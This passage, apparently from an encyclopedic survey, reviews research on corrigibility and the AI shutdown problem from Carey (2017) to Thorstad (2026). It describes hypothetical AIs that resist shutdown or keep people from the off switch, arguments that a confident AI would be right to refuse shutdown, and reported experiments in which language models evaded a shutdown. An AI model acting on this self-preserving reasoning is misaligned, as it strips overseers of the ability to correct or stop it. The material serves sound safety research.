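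Decision theories handle this differently. Causal decision theory judges an action by what it would cause. In its simplest form, it uses the beliefs the traveller held before they began to decide. If they thought they had only a 0.01% chance of going to Aleppo, they conclude that Death expects them in Damascus and flee to Aleppo, 99.99% confident of surviving, when their real chance is zero. They would also pay $1 for a ticket that pays $11 if they live.

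In a more careful version, the traveller revises their beliefs as they notice what they are about to do, but then never settles on either city. The usual fix is to let them choose at random, with even odds. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that this fails if Death can also foresee how the indecision will end. The undecided traveller is then certain to die, but each city, considered by itself, seems to offer a 50% chance of survival, so either looks better than staying undecided.

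An agent using evidential decision theory judges an action by what it would be evidence for, so it treats both cities as fatal and picks the more comfortable one. An agent using logical decision theory looks for the best general policy, which depends on how Death decides whom to warn. If Death warns only people whom the warning will not save, and collects the others without notice, the best policy is to stay in Damascus, because someone who always flees is exposed to fatal accidents in both cities.

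Arbital's AI can shut down and leave matters to people, an option that the traveller lacks. It would believe that all its other reasoning about ΔU leads to the wrong answer. Suppose the traveller could also take refuge somewhere safe, worth 0.6 of a full escape. An evidential agent would take the refuge, since it expects 0 from either city. So would a causal agent that thought each city equally likely to be fatal, because it would expect only 0.5 from either. The simplest causal agent would still set off for Aleppo, expecting 0.9999.

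In the dilemma, Death announces that the traveller will choose the wrong refuge, and the traveller takes this as given. Giving an AI the corresponding belief about itself is harder than choosing the refuge. The AI would need a ΔU that produced this belief, made the programmers' attempt to shut it down evidence for the belief, and preserved the belief through every later update. Arbital did not offer such a ΔU. It noted that some non-standard decision theories can represent the dilemma well, but doubted whether any of them yields reasoning that designers could adapt for corrigibility.

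## Replies, counter-replies and other routes, 2017 to 2026

Critics and defenders of value uncertainty disagree about what Arbital's page on updated deference shows. One reading is that uncertainty itself doesn't keep an AI deferential for long. The other, which defenders mostly favor, is that the AI in the example started with a bad prior, one that left out what people want or tied it to the wrong evidence.

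### A sign error in the reward function

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, calculated how much harm a mistake of this kind can do. The paper uses an assistance game, in which a machine maximises a person's utility function but has to learn that function from what the person does. (Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, is an older name for such games.) The machine can take a safe action or a risky one. The value of the risky action depends on a number θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The person knows θ and gives orders, and the machine assumes that those orders are almost always right.

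| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, as a faulty machine values it | 2 | 54 |

The true value of the risky action is 2 − 52θ. There is a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong and wrote 2 + 52θ. When ordered to play safe, a machine with the correct formula infers that θ is probably 1 and obeys. A machine with the wrong formula is just as uncertain about θ and updates on the same order, but it prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so nothing it learns about θ can change its choice.

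The error does harm only when θ is 1, so there is a 5% chance that the person loses 50, an expected loss of 2.5, whatever they order. Since the person can never gain more than 2, the game is not worth playing. Even with the best possible orders, it is worth about −1.05.

An off switch makes no difference if the machine decides for itself whether to obey it. The faulty machine values shutdown at 0 and the risky action at 2 or more, so it carries on. Carey then hard-coded the machine to obey shutdown orders, so the person can order the safe action and then order a shutdown. A working machine takes the safe action at once and scores 1. A faulty one starts towards the risky action but has to stop on the way, so it scores 0. The average score is 0.9.

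This works only if the faulty machine has to pass through a state where the person can order it to shut down. If the machine can reach the risky payoff by another route, it will, and the expected loss is again 2.5. Carey considered rewarding the machine for shutting down. A large reward makes a working machine shut down too, so the game is worth nothing. A reward equal to what the machine would expect from carrying on, similar to Armstrong's utility indifference, works if taking the other route lowers the machine's payoff. It fails if that route raises the payoff even slightly, for example because the machine can use the switch's parts for something else.

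Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the machine's beliefs about the person's utility are correct given the evidence. Carey thought this assumption defeats the purpose of an off switch, which people need when their other precautions have failed. To satisfy the assumption, designers would have to make the machine uncertain about everything that could matter and rely on approximations, any of which could contain a mistake. Carey preferred to look for systems that obey shutdown orders under a weaker assumption, for example that one small, verified module works.

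Designers can catch some errors with a trial period, in which the machine follows orders while checking how well its model predicts them. This would probably catch the sign error, because the faulty machine predicts that the person will always order the risky action. But it would miss an error that made no difference until the trial ended.

### Russell and Yudkowsky in 2022

Carey's machine has an error built into it, and Russell doubts that a careful designer would build anything like it. He and Yudkowsky argued the point in an exchange that Scott Alexander published on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's group at Berkeley.

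Alexander imagines an AI that has learned one thing about people, that they have a favourite colour. It intends to fill the universe with paperclips in that colour. When its makers go to switch it off, they argue that if it lets them take over, whatever they make will at least be the right colour. The AI asks what their favourite colour is. They tell it red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips.

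Russell replied that an AI could become certain of something so bad only if its prior had ruled out everything else. With a sound prior, which starts out weak and excludes nothing, the AI converges gradually on the truth, and in the meantime it acts cautiously, asks permission and keeps observing. Russell added that a prior could even exclude the true utility function and still serve people well, because a near miss that gave them 99.9% of the achievable utility would probably still leave them far better off than their own efforts would.

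Russell's near miss is close to the truth in its results, which is a demanding standard. Suppose a utility function agrees with V on 999 of 1,000 outcomes, none of them worth more than 1, but assigns 10 to the last outcome, which V values at 0. The two functions differ on only one outcome, but a powerful maximiser of the first will pursue that outcome. Alexander remarked that the argument for resistance applies even if the AI's target is only 0.1% off. That is true, but how much harm the resistance does depends on which outcomes the error affects.

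An AI stops learning when it expects that further evidence isn't worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. Yudkowsky believed that under any rule anyone knew how to state, the AI's average utility function at that point would be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. This was a forecast about rules that nobody had written yet, and he gave no general proof. He did offer to show how any rule stated in plain English would either mean nothing or kill people. Russell described the properties of a good prior but did not write one down.

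Russell and Yudkowsky came closer to agreement on whether learning values is progress at all. Alexander had suggested that it only moves the problem up a level, because someone still has to get the rule for learning right the first time. Russell replied that writing an algorithm for square roots and proving it correct also moves the problem up a level, but is clearly progress over guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky granted that learning values was progress, but answered that if the rule leads to the wrong values, the AI is just as hard to correct as if it hadn't learned them. A perfect rule would produce what Yudkowsky calls a Sovereign, an AI good enough that nobody needs to stop or redirect it. But an AI built with one line of that rule missing would not let its makers add the line.

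Russell also asked what could be wrong with an AI that just keeps observing. People have no reason to object if observing is guaranteed to be harmless. Otherwise, the AI should ask first, as in the off-switch game. But Arbital's sixth policy also involves keeping people away from the switch, and an AI that asked permission for that would expect them to refuse.

Another disagreement was whether anyone could build such an AI. Alexander had written that nobody knew how to make modern systems play assistance games. Russell thought this was true only of deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with more programmable methods, such as the search that AlphaZero uses to play board games. Yudkowsky agreed that such systems could pursue a clearly defined goal in a fully known environment, but said nobody knew how to direct one at paperclips in the outside world rather than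 at a webcam image that looks like paperclips.

Alexander sided with neither Russell nor Yudkowsky. He thought Russell's case made sense unless the AI could end up with an uncorrectably wrong model of what people want, in which case Yudkowsky's did.

### When the true values are among the candidates

Suppose V is among the functions the AI considers possible, and the AI learns that V is correct. People then do better by their own standards if the AI refuses to shut down, because it scores nearly 1 where they would score 0.6. The programmers who tried to shut it down were therefore mistaken. On this view, the harm comes entirely from a prior that gave V no probability, and fully updated deference is not a separate problem.

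A prior that avoids this is easy to describe. It gives some probability to every utility function a computer program can express, and more to those with shorter programs. No one could compute with such a prior exactly, but Arbital raised a different difficulty.

Even an agent that gives V some probability must also interpret the evidence correctly. In the comments on Michael Cohen's post about information gain, Rohin Shah wrote that the problem of fully updated deference was not very compelling, and gave two other reasons for rejecting utility uncertainty as a plan for superintelligent AI. The first is that it is hard to guarantee that the prior includes the truth, which Shah took to be Carey's point. The second is that a Bayesian agent has to know how likely each observation would be if a given utility function were correct. Shah pointed out that these likelihoods are not facts about the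 world, so the designer has no way to be sure of getting them right.

For example, suppose an AI starts with a 50% chance that someone wants a certain plan. Its designer assumed that people who want the plan say no 60% of the time, out of modesty, and that people who don't want it say no only 40% of the time. One refusal then raises the AI's confidence that the person wants the plan to 60%, and ten refusals raise it to 98%. If the person doesn't want the plan, each refusal moves the AI further from the truth, even though its prior gave the truth an even chance. Cohen was not convinced that this problem is prohibitively hard, but agreed that the likelihoods would have to be ones the AI could not game.

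Shah thought that if both difficulties somehow vanished, it would be fine for the AI to maximise expected utility, even though the AI would prevent people from shutting it down. It would be "aligned but not corrigible". A better prior therefore addresses the fear of catastrophe, but it doesn't make uncertainty a lasting source of corrigibility.

That is a serious failing for researchers who want corrigibility as insurance. They expect any prior they write to be wrong, or they doubt that any amount of human behaviour would be enough to determine what people value. They want an off switch that works even then, and a defence that assumes a good prior doesn't give them one.

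Uncertainty might still be useful for a while if the AI won't stop learning for a long time, or if research into human values stays ahead of AI capabilities. But anyone with a prior good enough to rely on could use it more safely by first letting a less powerful system learn from it, then inspecting the resulting values before giving them to a more capable agent. Competition is another obstacle, because developers tend to select systems more for acting effectively than for having well-calibrated uncertainty.

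### Whether anyone should want unlimited deference

Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, published in late 2025, discusses MIRI's idea of an agent that keeps believing it may be flawed no matter how much it learns. Gillen thinks such an agent is possible in principle, because a toy prior that never updates on certain abstract beliefs is easy to construct. He thinks putting such a prior into a realistic general reasoner would be an impressive achievement.

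In the comments, RogerDearnaley, who writes about alignment on LessWrong, objected that fully updated deference is "asking for the impossible", because it would require a rational agent to let people change its mind indefinitely without ever concluding that they were confused or not telling the truth. Dearnaley accepts that a good reasoner will eventually stop deferring and treat people only as a source of data, but thinks that by then the reasoner will work out human values at least as well as people could by correcting it.

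Dearnaley also denied that a Bayesian agent ever stops being correctable. If the sun failed to rise in the east, people who had always been sure it would would change their minds within a few days. Similarly, an AI that thought it understood human values should be astonished to see frightened people trying to shut it down. Dearnaley argued that after about 30 bits of surprise, equivalent to seeing a one-in-a-billion event, a good reasoner would suspect that it had never considered the right hypothesis and would start looking for it.

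Dearnaley is mistaken in saying that a Bayesian agent's next update is as likely to lower its confidence as to raise it. Only the average change has to be zero. An agent that is 99% sure, and about to see conclusive evidence, has a 99% chance of becoming certain and a 1% chance of finding that it was wrong. It can therefore expect to be right and plan accordingly, as Arbital's AI does.

The suggestion about missing hypotheses is stronger. An ideal Bayesian can never raise a probability from zero, but a real reasoner works with a limited list of hypotheses and can add to it. Carey's faulty machine illustrates how much surprise might be needed to prompt an addition. If the machine assumes the person gives a random order 1% of the time, it assigns a probability of only 0.5% to an order to play safe, so receiving one is about 7.6 bits of surprise. Four such orders would reach Dearnaley's threshold,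 but the machine receives only two orders before it does the damage, one to play safe and one to shut down.

In other cases the AI might never be surprised. If its designers accidentally swapped the labels on two hypotheses, it would take the behaviour of people who want U2 as evidence that U3 is correct. It would still predict that behaviour as well as it would with the right labels. It would expect people to reach for the switch, and when they did, it would see no reason to look for a new hypothesis. This is an extreme form of Shah's worry about likelihoods, since better prediction cannot fix it.

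Gillen answered that the kind of AI Dearnaley described behaves corrigibly at first but stops after some number of updates, whereas corrigibility is supposed to last. When Dearnaley disputed this, Gillen referred to the problem of fully updated deference and soon left the discussion, so the suggestion about missing hypotheses received no detailed reply. Both agreed that uncertainty alone cannot produce unlimited deference, but only Gillen considered this a defect.

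### Putting deference into the goal

Arbital concluded that an AI still learning T is about as corrigible as one that had T from the start. Designers can still make T include obedience to a shutdown order. Several recent proposals do something like this, so they do not need the AI to remain unsure of its values.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi proposes giving an agent five separate utility functions, ranked in strict order: deference to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, having a low impact on the world, and finally the agent's ordinary task, whose reward is capped. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task cannot make up for a failure higher in the order. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a single round of the partially observable off-switch game, and extends the guarantees to settings with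 many steps.

Another proposal from 2025, the corrigibility transformation, first gives the agent a way to reject any change to its goal without penalty, so it gains nothing by hiding the switch or fighting its programmers. The designers then have it choose, at each step, the action that would be best if it were going to reject changes, but they don't let it reject them. The agent therefore behaves as if it had no reason to resist, and the programmers' changes go through.

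Benavoli and colleagues combine uncertainty and incomparable options with a preference for following the person's instruction, whether it is to shut down or to stay on. They admit that this would be hard for a robot to learn from data about people's preferences, although the idea is simple.

Benavoli and colleagues also want the shutdown instruction to count infinitely more than the task, so that the robot would never risk disobeying it to do the task better. With any finite weight, the robot would accept a small enough chance of evading shutdown in return for a large enough gain on the task. If obeying is worth 100 and a plan would add 2 to the value of the task, the robot would follow the plan even at a 1% risk of disobedience, because that risk lowers the expected value of obeying by only 1.

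In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions whether the danger justifies measures like these. The usual argument is that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay on. Thorstad replies that an agent may have several goals, and some, such as respect for human preferences, may favour shutting down. To support fears of human extinction, the argument must also show that agents would resist shutdown when their actions were leading to catastrophe. But a catastrophe would defeat many of the goals agents might have.

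Thorstad also finds the experimental evidence thin. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate also fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over everything else. Thorstad notes that most of the models complied and that no serious harm was at stake. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply. These results come from trained language models, so they are also weak evidence of how an agent that maximises expected utility under a ΔU would behave.

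According to Thorstad, technical fixes for the shutdown problem carry a high "safety tax", meaning that they make AI systems less useful. The tax would be especially high for an agent that gave absolute priority to avoiding even the smallest risk of missing a shutdown instruction, because it would put off its work indefinitely as long as checking the switch again could reduce that risk at all.
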